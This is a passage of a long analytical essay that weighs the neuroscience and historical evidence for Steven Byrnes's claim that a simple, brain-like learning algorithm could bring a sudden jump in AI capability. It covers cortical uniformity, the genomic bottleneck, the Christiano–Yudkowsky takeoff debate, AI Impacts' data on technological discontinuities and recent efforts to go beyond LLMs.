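The cortex is a few millimetres thick, and most of it has six layers of nerve cells. Byrnes describes it as 100 million repeating units. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all such units do the same basic job, a hypothesis called cortical uniformity. On this view, a region handles vision because its input comes from the eyes, and it would handle hearing if its input came from the ears.

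Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT tested the idea on newborn ferrets. The researchers removed the brain structures where nerve fibres from the eyes usually end, and cut off the input to the auditory thalamus, the relay station for hearing. Fibres from the eyes then grew there instead, so the auditory cortex received visual signals. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) found that many cells in this cortex came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000) rewired only one side of the brain and trained the ferrets to go to one spout for a light and another for a sound. When a light appeared where only the rewired side could detect it, the ferrets went to the spout for light. They lost this ability when the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex. But the ferrets' sight through the rewired cortex had been less sharp than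 normal, and its map of preferred angles was less orderly than the visual cortex's.

Blindness provides similar evidence in people. When people blind from an early age read Braille, their visual cortex becomes active, and they made more mistakes when Cohen and colleagues (1997) disrupted it with magnetic pulses. One woman, blind from early life, lost the ability to read Braille after strokes damaged her visual cortex on both sides. Bedny and colleagues (2011) found that parts of the visual cortex respond to spoken sentences in people born blind. Makin and Krakauer (2023) argue that in such cases, the region is mostly making more use of abilities and connections it already had. Even if they are right, the visual cortex must be able to do something useful with words.

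The regions do differ. The motor cortex has almost no fourth layer, while the main visual area in primates has a thick one and about twice as many nerve cells under each patch of surface. Cell atlases, which record the genes active in individual cells, also show differences. Tasic and colleagues (2018) compared the visual cortex of mice with a motor area at the far end of the sheet. Nearly all types of inhibitory cell, which dampen the activity of other cells, occurred in both areas, but most types of excitatory cell occurred in only one. Jorstad and colleagues (2023) found the same 24 broad classes of cell in all eight regions of the human cortex they studied, but the proportions differed, and the visual cortex was the most unusual region.

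This is roughly what one would expect if all regions shared a basic circuit that evolution had adjusted for different inputs. The atlases don't show whether the regions also share a learning rule, because they record gene activity, not what the cells compute. Differences in cell types don't rule out a shared rule, since engineers train transformers of many sizes on text, images and sound with the same basic method. But the ferret experiments only replaced one sense with another. Nobody has shown that visual cortex could learn to do the planning that the frontal lobes do, and founding a company depends more on planning than on seeing lines.

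### What the brain knows at birth

Byrnes says that the cortex starts from random connections, like an LLM before pretraining. Zador (2019) instead emphasises innate structure in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*. He argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning algorithms, and that animals learn quickly because their brains are already highly structured at birth. *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives examples of built-in behaviour: mice react to looming shapes, newly hatched turtles head for the sea, and human babies respond to face-like patterns even in the womb.

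If the human cortex came with much of this knowledge, people could learn from little data without a better learning algorithm. But Byrnes can accept the examples, because he attributes built-in behaviour mostly to other parts of the brain. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* he describes a learning subsystem, centred on the cortex, that builds a model of the world and plans ahead. A separate subsystem calculates the rewards and does many other things. Mice do react to looming shapes largely through the superior colliculus, an old structure beneath the cortex, and turtles have no six-layered cortex.

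Experiments on monkeys fit this division fairly well. Monkeys, like people, normally develop small patches of cortex that respond mainly to faces. Arcaro and colleagues (2017) raised monkeys that never saw a face, and these patches did not form. The monkeys did develop patches for hands, which they saw constantly. Yet Arcaro and Livingstone (2017) found that the visual cortex of newborn monkeys already contains orderly maps of the visual field. The cortex seems to start with a rough plan of what connects to what and to learn most of the content from experience.

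Some of that plan comes from a kind of training before birth. Waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina before the eyes can see, and help organise the connections further along the visual pathway. A genome can specify a source of such patterns in very little space. The waves may prepare the visual cortex in roughly the way that training on cellular automata prepared language models for text.

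### The parts beneath the cortex

In a footnote, Byrnes adds that the cortex works together with the thalamus, the basal ganglia and other structures. The thalamus passes signals from the senses to the cortex and between regions of the cortex. The basal ganglia help select actions and learn from dopamine, which rises when things turn out better than expected and so acts much like an error signal in RL. The cerebellum fine-tunes movements and their timing. If a tone always comes just before a puff of air to the eye, a rabbit learns to blink at the tone. The rabbit can learn this without a cortex but not without a cerebellum.

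Ganguli (2026), a Stanford physicist who studies both brains and AI, stresses in *Toward a Science of Intelligence* that vertebrates have kept this arrangement for 500 million years and that each part has its own learning rules. He thinks very data-efficient AI may need a similar division of labour, rather than one uniform network trained end to end. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1*, who has built models of the basal ganglia, thinks the cortex does roughly the same kind of thing as a transformer. On this view, LLMs mainly lack an equivalent of the structures beneath the cortex, and AGI will be an LLM with some extra parts. In another exchange, Byrnes says developers already know the learning methods those other parts use, and that the cortex is the "secret sauce".

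Cases of missing or damaged brain regions suggest that he is right to focus on the cortex. Cats that lose their entire cortex in infancy still walk, eat, groom themselves and mate, so the cortex isn't needed for basic daily activities. The cerebellum contains about four fifths of the brain's nerve cells, yet doctors have described a few people born without one who can walk and hold a conversation. They have poor balance and slurred speech, and often some intellectual disability. But damage to both sides of the thalamus can be as disabling as damage to the cortex itself, so the cortex alone can't run whatever algorithm produces human intelligence.

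### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, which takes two bits to record:

3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes

Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* uses a whole byte for each letter of the genome. Comparisons between species suggest that natural selection preserves only about 8 percent of the genome, or 60 megabytes, and this has to specify the liver and the immune system as well as the brain. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* puts the part that codes for the brain at just one megabyte, without giving a source.

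A complete wiring diagram of the human cortex would take far more space than the genome has. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that listing the cortex's connections would take at least 10¹⁵ bits. A roundworm's genome could easily hold its wiring diagram, since a table of every possible connection between its 302 nerve cells has only about 90,000 entries. In larger animals the wiring diagram exceeds what the genome can hold, a mismatch that Zador, a co-author of the paper, calls the genomic bottleneck. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) puts the mismatch at a factor of a million or more.

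| What has to be stored | Size |
|---|---|
| The part of the genome that selection seems to preserve | 60 megabytes |
| The whole genome | 750 megabytes |
| A model with 5 trillion parameters, at two bytes each | 10 terabytes |
| The connections of the human cortex (Shuvaev and colleagues) | at least 125 terabytes |

Our genes could pass on very little of what our ancestors experienced. At four bits per token, 15 trillion tokens of text contain 6 × 10¹³ bits, ten thousand times what a genome can hold. Much of what an LLM learns, such as contract law or the programming language Python, is also far too recent for anyone to have inherited. Both facts weaken a common objection to comparing people with LLMs, that evolution has already pretrained the human brain.

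A genome has room for a learning rule, a plan of the brain's layout and a set of rewards. Patel compares evolution's contribution to finding good hyperparameters (the settings of a training run) and good loss functions (which define what counts as an error). On this view, the equivalent of training the weights still happens within each lifetime. So the genome's small size is good evidence against inherited weights, but we can't tell from it whether the learning rule, the layout or the rewards make people data-efficient.

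### How far wiring compresses

A short rule can generate a large network, so a small genome might still pass on a good deal of knowledge. Shuvaev and colleagues tested this with two artificial networks. The larger one, which stood for the brain, had about 600,000 weights and learned to recognise handwritten digits. The smaller one, which stood for the genome, had about 2,000. Given the labels of any two cells in the large network, it had to output the strength of the connection between them. The researchers repeated three steps:

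1. Train the large network on digits for a short time.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the large network's weights from the labels of the cells.
3. Reset the large network to the weights that the small one produces.

The small network generated a large one 322 times its size, which recognised 94 percent of new digits without any further training. A fully trained network recognised 98 percent, and guessing would give 10 percent. With 1,038-fold compression, the large network still recognised 79 percent. On a harder test with colour photographs of ten kinds of object, 92-fold compression gave 76 percent before any further training, compared with 89 percent after full training.

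If a language model's weights could be compressed a thousandfold without losing much, a model with 5 trillion parameters would still take 10 gigabytes, 13 times the size of the whole genome. The argument that we can't inherit anything like an LLM therefore still holds, though by a smaller margin. But the knowledge needed to recognise a digit, or perhaps a snake, would take only a few kilobytes. How well wiring compresses also seems to depend on the task. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), the weights for a memory task, comparing an input with an earlier one, were consistently harder to compress than the weights for telling odd counts from even ones.

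The experiments give less support to Zador's suggestion that inherited wiring lets animals learn fast. The compressed photograph network had a head start, but from there it improved no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same level. When Shuvaev and colleagues trained the compressed digit network on pictures of clothing, it did slightly worse than a network with random weights, as if it had to unlearn the digits first. However, a network learned to read house numbers faster when its first two layers came from the compressed photograph network than when they came from the uncompressed one. Early layers usually detect simple features such as edges, so compression may have kept what was generally useful. This advantage is modest, far smaller than a saving of several orders of magnitude in data.

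### Rewards from evolution

Marblestone thinks that built-in rewards were evolution's main contribution. He, Wayne and Kording (2016) proposed that the brain trains different regions on different objectives, and that these objectives change as a child develops. For example, a newborn might have only a crude detector for two dark spots above a third. If the baby finds such patterns rewarding to look at, it will spend its first weeks looking at faces, and its cortex can then learn the details. The detector would take up almost no space in the genome but would affect years of learning.

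If this is right, the brain's learning algorithm could be simple while its objectives are many and complex. An engineer who had only the algorithm would then build a machine that learns slowly or learns the wrong things. It is unclear how many of the objectives matter for general intelligence. People who can't feel pain because of a fault in a single gene typically have normal intelligence, so pain seems unnecessary. Curiosity is more likely to matter, but agents such as Agent57 already have a simple version of it.

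### One core or twenty parts

Sixty megabytes is small for a trained network but large for an algorithm. As plain text, it would fill about a hundred books, whereas the code that defines and trains a basic GPT model takes a few hundred lines on top of standard software. The genome limits how complicated the brain's design can be, but a design well under that limit could still be very hard to work out.

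To make this objection concrete, one commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* suggests that the brain might depend on about twenty innovations, each of which is hard to discover and makes an animal somewhat smarter. The genome has room for twenty, and the commenter thinks the layers of the cortex could easily account for six. Researchers who had found only a few of the innovations might have an AI as capable as an unskilled worker, or one that was extremely expensive to run, and would need much more work to find the rest.

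The same commenter argues that the brain's algorithm probably does something useful before it is complete. Evolution works by local search, building on changes that are useful when they appear. So each of the twenty parts should have been useful without the later ones, although one may have contributed most of the total value. Another commenter replies that this may not help people who copy the brain. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may find that nothing moves until the last piece is in place. Rat brains might also already contain all the fundamental ideas, in which case much of the later evolution would have gone into problems that a computer doesn't have, such as blood supply and brain cancer.

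Byrnes replies that nothing about the brain's evolution contradicts his claim. In his view, an AI missing even one essential part would also fail to do anything impressive that LLMs can't, so researchers would be almost finished by the time anyone noticed. This supports his expectation of a sudden jump but not his claim of simplicity, because the same argument would apply to a brain with twenty essential parts.

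The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that intelligence has a core. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), an exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on Aaronson's blog, Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. He argues that there are therefore as many intelligences as there are combinations of goals and environments. So he expects no "wonder algorithm", "just better and better gadgets".

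The writer Sarah Constantin objected that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and that Pinker himself accepts this as evidence of a general factor. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker replies that cars with powerful engines also tend to have better sound systems, but an overall rating doesn't explain how engines work. He is right that the correlation doesn't reveal a mechanism. Aaronson answers the wider argument by pointing to the general-purpose computer, which can write documents, play music, keep a calendar and do sums. He imagines a nineteenth-century sceptic hearing about such a machine, who could reasonably have asked why one device should do such different things.

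LLMs are so far evidence against Pinker on this point. One network can now translate, write programs and answer legal questions, tasks that used to need separate systems. Pinker could still be right that no method of learning works in every possible environment, but Byrnes's argument requires only a method as general as human learning.

Some crows make tools and ravens can plan ahead, even though their ancestors separated from ours more than 300 million years ago and their brains have no six-layered cortex. If evolution produced flexible problem-solving twice, doing so probably doesn't take twenty unlikely discoveries in a row. But birds and mammals could also have inherited many of the necessary parts from their common ancestor, and no bird has developed science.

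### Whether machine learning has already found it

Byrnes says that nobody knows how the cortex works. There are dozens of conflicting theories about what its layers do, and the toy simulations based on them have no practical use. He argues that a simulation based on a correct and complete theory could do everything the cortex does, including science. That is a reasonable test of a complete theory, but a small simulation could fail it even if the theory were correct. A tiny transformer trained on a page of text isn't impressive either, and its designers could hardly have predicted from it what the same method would do with trillions of tokens.

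Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, thinks machine learning has already discovered many of the secrets of the cortex. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* cites him to argue that Byrnes is looking for something researchers may already have. The commenter adds that several network designs quite unlike the transformer now perform about as well, but none does much better. This suggests that progress comes mostly from scale and less from the choice of design. Another reader points out that these designs may all share a weakness of the general approach.

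Artificial networks come to resemble the brain in some ways. Yamins and colleagues (2014) compared object-recognition networks with recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys. The better a network recognised objects, the better its internal activity predicted the activity of the monkeys' nerve cells, even though the researchers had not trained the networks to match the recordings. But this similarity is in what the two systems have learned, and different learning methods can produce similar results.

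The methods look less alike. According to *The neuroscience of transformers*, the cortex is full of feedback and sideways connections, whereas many of the most successful early deep networks passed signals mainly in one direction. Backpropagation also doesn't update connections locally, meaning according to what happens around each one, but the same paper describes the brain as evidence that networks can become intelligent through local updates.

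If Millidge is right about learning as well, AI companies already use a fairly simple algorithm like the brain's, and something else would have to explain why children need so few words. The Chinchilla formula suggests that a larger network would account for little of the difference, so most of it would have to come from the brain's layout, its rewards or the way children gather experience.

### Chimpanzees

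The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated six or seven million years ago, perhaps 300,000 generations. That is little time for evolution to build a complicated new mechanism, and the human brain looks much like an enlarged primate brain. Azevedo and colleagues (2009) counted about 86 billion nerve cells in it, 16 billion of them in the cortex, close to what they would expect in a primate of our size. Jorstad and colleagues (2023) compared one region of the cortex across humans, chimpanzees, gorillas and two kinds of monkey, and found largely the same types of cell and only a few hundred genes with a distinctively human pattern of activity. The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Nerve cells come from precursor cells that multiply by dividing, so fewer than two extra rounds of doubling would triple their number.

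This is the best biological evidence for a simple algorithm, because it suggests that much of the final step to human intelligence was enlargement. But it only limits how complex the difference between humans and chimpanzees can be. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to build what the two species share, and an engineer starting from nothing has to reproduce that too. The comparison also shows that an animal can have almost the same algorithm as humans and still use only simple tools, such as stones for cracking nuts. Size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since long-finned pilot whales appear to have about twice as many neurons in the cortex as people.

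Learning from others may be a large part of what sets people apart from chimpanzees. Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged two and a half. The two groups did about equally well on problems about space, quantity and cause, but the children did far better on problems that involved communication, learning from a demonstration or understanding someone else's intentions. The children still had most of their mental development ahead of them, so the results are limited evidence about adults, but they suggest that the difference in social learning appears early.

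### One brain and many

Our species is about 300,000 years old and farming is about 12,000, so for 96 percent of that time the brain design that Byrnes cites produced neither farming nor science. He is right that the brain didn't need to change first, because people whose ancestors separated long before anyone farmed can all learn physics. Instead, people became able to learn more from each other and from earlier generations. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes European explorers who starved in places where local people had lived comfortably for centuries. The explorers had the same kind of brain but didn't know how to find and prepare the local food.

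Culture also helps explain why a modern student needs so little data. Ganguli points out that adults teach children things in a carefully chosen order, and that each generation passes on its most useful knowledge in books. A student who learns Newton's mechanics in a few months works from explanations that teachers have improved for more than three centuries. Ganguli thinks that matching human data efficiency may take a science of "machine teaching" as well as better learning methods.

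Byrnes answers that brains create culture as well as absorbing it, and gives the example of Nicaraguan Sign Language. When Nicaragua opened new schools for deaf children in the late 1970s, pupils who had no common language invented one, and it developed a grammar. He says an LLM trained on no grammatical text would never produce grammatical language. The Nicaraguan case is good evidence that people do more than imitate, but it took a community. Deaf children who grow up alone among hearing people usually invent only a much simpler system of gestures, and in Nicaragua much of the grammar developed as younger children learned from older ones. Artificial networks can also invent a simple language when they have a reason to communicate. Mordatch and Abbeel (2017) trained agents to cooperate in a simple simulated world, where they developed a small vocabulary and combined the words in regular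 ways.

Human history is therefore evidence of what millions of brains can do over thousands of years, or what one brain can do when it learns from the others. Many copies of a machine might do the same, but researchers who reproduced only a single brain's learning algorithm would not yet have reproduced what led to science.

### Existence, simplicity and discovery

People are very data-efficient learners. If the brain is a physical system that a computer can imitate in principle, as Aaronson assumes in his debate with Pinker, then some program could learn as people do. But a person learns with a whole brain, inherited rewards, a body and years of teaching. The human example proves that this combination works, but it doesn't show how much the learning rule contributes.

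The evidence from ferrets, shared cell types and the short time since our split from chimpanzees makes a fairly compact learning rule plausible, but none of it rules out a brain with twenty necessary parts. Even a simple learning rule in the cortex might need complicated rewards and a carefully organised set of other brain structures to work well.

The argument gives little reason to think people will find the algorithm soon. Evolution found it by testing countless animals over a very long time. Researchers have an advantage because they can study a finished brain, and Byrnes expects that once they understand roughly how it works, some 100,000 existing neuroscience papers will quickly supply the details. So far, no one has reached that rough understanding from those papers. Biologists have had a nearly complete wiring diagram of the roundworm's 302 nerve cells since 1986, and they still can't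 use it to reproduce everything the worm does. The diagram shows which cells connect, but not how strong each connection is or how experience changes it, and a learning algorithm has to specify those changes.

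## Whether someone would already have found it

If a simple learning algorithm could lead to superintelligence on cheap hardware, whoever found it could become extremely rich, and capable people have been looking for decades. So it is fair to ask why nobody has found it. Byrnes calls this a classic objection in the style of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI.

Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, and so should come first. If a company could raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, another company could have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that merely transformed the economy, and it would have made enormous profits. Companies therefore take each step as soon as it is profitable, and nobody gets the chance to take a hundred steps at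 once. He also thought that breakthroughs from a single "secret sauce" have been rare in history, and that AI applications had so far owed relatively little to key insights.

The objection is stronger if the supposed algorithm is cheaper to find and more powerful. Suppose looking for it takes ten people one year and $5 million, and finding it would be worth $100 billion. An investor should pay for the search even if its chance of success is only one in 10,000, since the expected return is $10 million. There are enough rich investors to fund many such searches. But this assumes investors can tell a one-in-10,000 idea from a worthless one, which is hard when nobody knows what the answer looks like.

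In 2021, Christiano debated the question with Yudkowsky in a long written exchange. Yudkowsky cited DeepMind's AlphaGo as an example of a sudden jump, because it was far better than earlier Go programs. Christiano replied that those programs were largely the work of individual programmers, and that one should expect a big jump when a large laboratory enters such a field. Improvement is harder where the leading groups have already spent a lot, because they have already made the easy improvements. Christiano expected companies to have put trillions of dollars into AI by the time it became really dangerous.

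Yudkowsky answered that a slightly worse version can exist without being worth anything. The first nuclear reactor was close to sustaining a chain reaction an hour before it did, but nobody could have sold power from it then. He also pointed out that no cryptocurrency came out a year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

Christiano's account of AlphaGo leaves some room for Byrnes's view, because it allows for a jump in an approach that few people have funded, and most of the money in AI has gone into LLMs. Christiano recognized that a newcomer could improve faster than the leaders and overtake them, but he was betting that people would start using the new method while it was still slightly worse than the old one. Byrnes is in effect betting against this, because LLMs can already do so much that a new method will struggle to attract attention or money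 until it does things they can't. Christiano wasn't certain either, and gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

### How often technology jumps

The most careful attempt to find out how often technologies jump is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers last updated substantially in 2020. They collected cases that looked like sudden progress, found historical data for each, and worked out how fast things had been improving beforehand. They measured the size of a jump in years:

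size of jump = (improvement ÷ earlier improvement per year) − years since the last data point

If something had been improving by 2 units a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress at the old rate, a jump of 95 years. The researchers called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departed from it.

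They examined 38 trends in 21 areas. Twenty of these had a jump of at least ten years, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. Ten events produced all the large, robust jumps:

| Year | Event | What it improved | Size of jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
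| 1858 | The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| 1918 | The Paris Gun, a German artillery piece | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 |
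| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| 1987 | A new ceramic superconductor | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Twelve trends out of 38 is 32 percent, but the researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat this as a loose upper limit for similar technologies. Trends averaged one large, robust jump per thousand years, or a 1 percent chance per decade. That figure is probably too low for modern technology, because it includes many slow centuries with poor data and most of the jumps came after 1800. When jumps did happen, they accounted for 14 percent of the progress in the average trend.

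Many of the jumps were in things few people were trying hard to improve, as Christiano would expect. Grace's summary of the research, *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), describes the *Great Eastern* as about five times as heavy as any earlier ship and a commercial failure that never filled its holds. The Paris Gun fired a shell 25 miles high mainly because the German army wanted to frighten a distant city. Trends in features that were not a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years' progress, compared with 0.7 for other trends.

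But some jumps happened where people were trying very hard. After 1957, physicists had a theory of superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, and they thought it ruled out superconductivity at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986, two researchers at an IBM laboratory found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature. Hardly anyone would have looked in that kind of material. Within a year, other researchers had found a related ceramic that worked above 90 degrees, and by 1988 the record was about 125. Of the ten events, this one is closest to what Byrnes expects, because an established field shared a mistaken idea about where to look, a very small team looked elsewhere, and others quickly improved on the result.

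Byrnes also expects the new method to seem unimportant until shortly before it overtakes everything else, and the first flight across the Atlantic shows how that can happen. In 1903, the Wright brothers' plane could fly at about the speed of a good ocean liner. Planes kept getting faster, but this had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing and crossed at four times the speed of the fastest liner. Anyone watching planes rather than crossing times would have expected this, and Grace says much the same about intercontinental missiles. People who knew which small experiments to watch might get similar warning of a new learning method.

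Two of the 38 trends were about AI, and neither had a jump of ten years or more. AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend in an image-recognition contest. Chess programs' ratings rose so smoothly that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out.

### Byrnes's exceptions

Byrnes agrees that technologies with extreme profit potential rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. He offers a few exceptions in *Foom & Doom 1* and adds two examples from science and mathematics. They differ a lot in how hard people were looking for the breakthrough.

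The torpedo bat, which has more of its wood where the batter usually hits the ball, became famous in March 2025, when the New York Yankees hit nine home runs in one game and several of their players were using it. The rules had always allowed this shape, and professional baseball pays very well for small advantages, so the bat is an example of people overlooking something simple for a long time. But its benefit is small and hard to measure, and few people had been working on the shape of bats.

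Bernard Sadow patented a suitcase with wheels in 1972, and Robert Plath, an airline pilot, invented the upright version with a long handle in 1987. Both ideas needed only parts that had existed for generations. Others had put wheels on luggage decades earlier, but few people bought it. The suitcase shows that buyers can ignore a good idea even after someone has found it.

Bitcoin is a better example. Its main ingredients, including chained records and puzzles that take a lot of computation to solve, had been public since the 1990s, and a small community had been trying to build digital cash. Someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto combined them in 2008. So the ingredients of an idea that eventually became worth more than a trillion dollars were available for about ten years before anyone put them together. But hardly any large company had been looking for it, and its value grew over many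 years. In late 2009, one dollar bought more than a thousand bitcoins.

Nuclear chain reactions, which Byrnes calls an arguable example, attracted far more money, but only after the main discovery. Physicists discovered the neutron in 1932 and found in late 1938 that uranium atoms can split. The first reactor ran in 1942 and the first bomb exploded in 1945. Once physicists understood the physics, they didn't miss the idea for long. Byrnes accepts this in a footnote, but replies that if people had to wait for nuclear physics, they may now be waiting for something not yet understood about learning.

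Grace notes that people understood nuclear weapons were possible only when it was already worth developing them on a huge scale. The same could be true of a new learning method, because the computers already exist. But building the bomb still took a large industrial project, which cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. In a LessWrong discussion, *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one writer says it is a mistake to attribute the suddenness of nuclear weapons entirely to physics, because they also required scaling up uranium and plutonium production. Another disagrees and accuses people of choosing the time window and the metric to fit a story.

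Byrnes's example from science is causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations. He says researchers were confused about it for decades until Judea Pearl and others provided a simple framework. Thousands of statisticians had good reason to want one, so this shows that many clever people can miss a simple idea for a long time. But there was no large prize and no clear test of success. Someone with the right idea in 1960 could have had trouble convincing anyone, whereas a much better learning algorithm would produce visibly better results.

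The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, comes closest to a long search with a large reward. A proof would bring a million-dollar prize and lasting fame, but nobody has found one. Byrnes uses it to show that a problem can simply be hard. As he says, a proof might still turn out to be elegant, but we can't know that the answer is simple while the problem is unsolved. A solved problem is a better example. For decades, mathematicians looked for a method guaranteed to decide quickly whether any given number is prime. In 2002, Manindra Agrawal and two students in India found one and described it in a nine-page paper that used mostly elementary mathematics.

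None of these examples has everything the supposed algorithm would need: a simple idea, an enormous reward, and a long, well-funded search by people who knew what they wanted. The prime-number method lacked the money, Bitcoin lacked the funded search, and nuclear weapons needed an enormous industrial effort. The examples show that the lack of success so far doesn't prove that the algorithm doesn't exist, but they don't show that such discoveries are common.

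### What made language models more efficient

In AI research, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computation developers needed to predict text equally well fell by a factor of about 22,000 from 2012 to 2023, halving every nine months on average. This looks like the steady progress that Christiano describes, and people often attribute it to a long series of small improvements.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested that explanation by removing the improvements of those years from small models one at a time and measuring how much efficiency each had added. Together, the tested improvements accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and the paper estimated that other published improvements added less than another tenfold. That left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

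They found much of the missing gain in the change from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The transformer, which Google published in 2017, can use all the earlier tokens directly. The researchers' LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as their transformer to reach an easy target for predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They estimated the gain at about 77 times for the computing budgets of 2017, close to the 60 times that Ho and colleagues had attributed to the same change.

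The gap grows because the two networks improve at different rates. Suppose an old method needs ten times the computation to halve its avoidable error, and a new one needs only five times. If they start out level, the new method is twice as efficient after one halving, four times after two and 128 times after seven. The other changes the researchers tested didn't behave this way. Adam, a better procedure for adjusting the weights, and the later refinements of the transformer seemed to save about the same proportion of computation at any size.

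So one idea accounts for most of the gain, which is closer to Byrnes's view of progress than to a long list of small steps. But its effect was gradual. In 2017 the transformer was a good new method for translation, and its advantage grew over the following years as companies spent more on computation. Nobody went from an unimpressive system to a world-changing one in a few weeks. If the next important idea also helps only at large scale, a researcher could try it on a small computer, see little benefit and give up. That would help explain why nobody has found it, but it would also mean that showing it works takes a large computer, which is the opposite of what Byrnes expects.

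An algorithm that learns from as little data as a child does should be easier to recognise. It ought to do very well in contests that are cheap to enter, such as BabyLM and Slowrun, but no team has won either by nearly as large a margin as such an algorithm should produce. One possible reason is that the method needs sensory input, a body or the right rewards, and so doesn't perform well on text alone.

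Byrnes examined the same record after a commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* cited it against him. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026), he argues that the usual story of a long tail of improvements is somewhat misleading. In a note added to *Foom & Doom 1*, he says that to the extent the story is true, it is because of features of LLMs that a brain-like system would not share, particularly their dependence on huge amounts of data and computation. His explanation is plausible for some improvements, such as better ways of filtering trillions of web pages, which would not help a system that doesn't read them. It is less convincing for the engineering that makes any large network train reliably and quickly.

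Even a very large saving can look ordinary against this trend. Byrnes guesses that the new kind of AI will need a thousandth of the computation that developers used to train LLMs in 2022. At one halving every nine months, a thousandfold saving is less than eight years of progress, so by itself it would not count as a ten-year jump in AI Impacts' study. But Byrnes also expects the new AI to be far more capable than those LLMs, which would make the saving extraordinary.

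### Dead ends and the bitter lesson

Several network designs, including RWKV, Mamba and xLSTM, have caught up with the transformer without pulling far ahead. xLSTM is a revised LSTM, so its success suggests that some of the transformer's original advantage came from fixable flaws in the LSTM. These results count against the idea that a better arrangement of layers remains to be found. They are weaker evidence about Byrnes's algorithm, since developers train all these networks in much the same way.

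Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, wrote in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers had repeatedly tried over 70 years to build human knowledge into their programs. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, simpler methods that could use more computation did better than these programs. Many people in AI took this as an argument for scaling up what already works rather than waiting for a clever new idea.

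But Sutton's two winning methods were search and learning, and a learning algorithm like the brain's would also be a general method. The lesson counts more against copying the brain's many special-purpose parts. Sutton doesn't think it favours LLMs. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he criticised them for depending on what people have written instead of learning from their own experience.

Deep learning also spent a long time in obscurity. Researchers had trained networks by backpropagation since the 1980s, but most of the field considered them a minor technique until AlexNet, which used the same basic method with more data and two gaming graphics cards. So the next method may already be in an old paper, and someone may only need to try it on a larger scale or add one missing detail. Christiano could answer that people did find deep learning early, and that it became important about as soon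 as computers were fast enough.

### The people looking now

Since 2024, investors have put several billion dollars into new companies that want something other than larger LLMs. The best-known groups, and one much smaller nonprofit, have these backers and plans:

| Group | Led by | Money raised | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever | About $3 billion by April 2025 | Mostly secret |
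| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | Over $1 billion | Trial and error, without human data |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun is chairman | About $1 billion | World models that predict abstract states |
| Flapping Airplanes | Ben and Asher Spector, Aidan Smith | $180 million | New training methods that need far less data |
| Thousand Brains Project | Founded by Jeff Hawkins | A few million dollars, partly from the Gates Foundation | A copy of how its founders think the cortex works |

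Only Flapping Airplanes has made data efficiency its main aim, and only the Thousand Brains Project is trying to copy the cortex directly. AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence are extending methods that LeCun and Silver had worked on for years. Both could succeed without finding anything like Byrnes's algorithm.

The Thousand Brains Project grew out of Numenta, which Hawkins co-founded in 2005 to work out how the cortex learns. Its software, Monty, consists of units modelled on small columns of cortex. Each unit moves a simulated sensor over an object and stores what it senses at each location, as a person might explore a cup with one finger. In 2025, the project reported that Monty could learn 77 household objects from little experience and add new ones without forgetting the old. This is data-efficient, but recognising a cup by its shape is far short of using language or doing science, and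 it came after twenty years of work on the theory.

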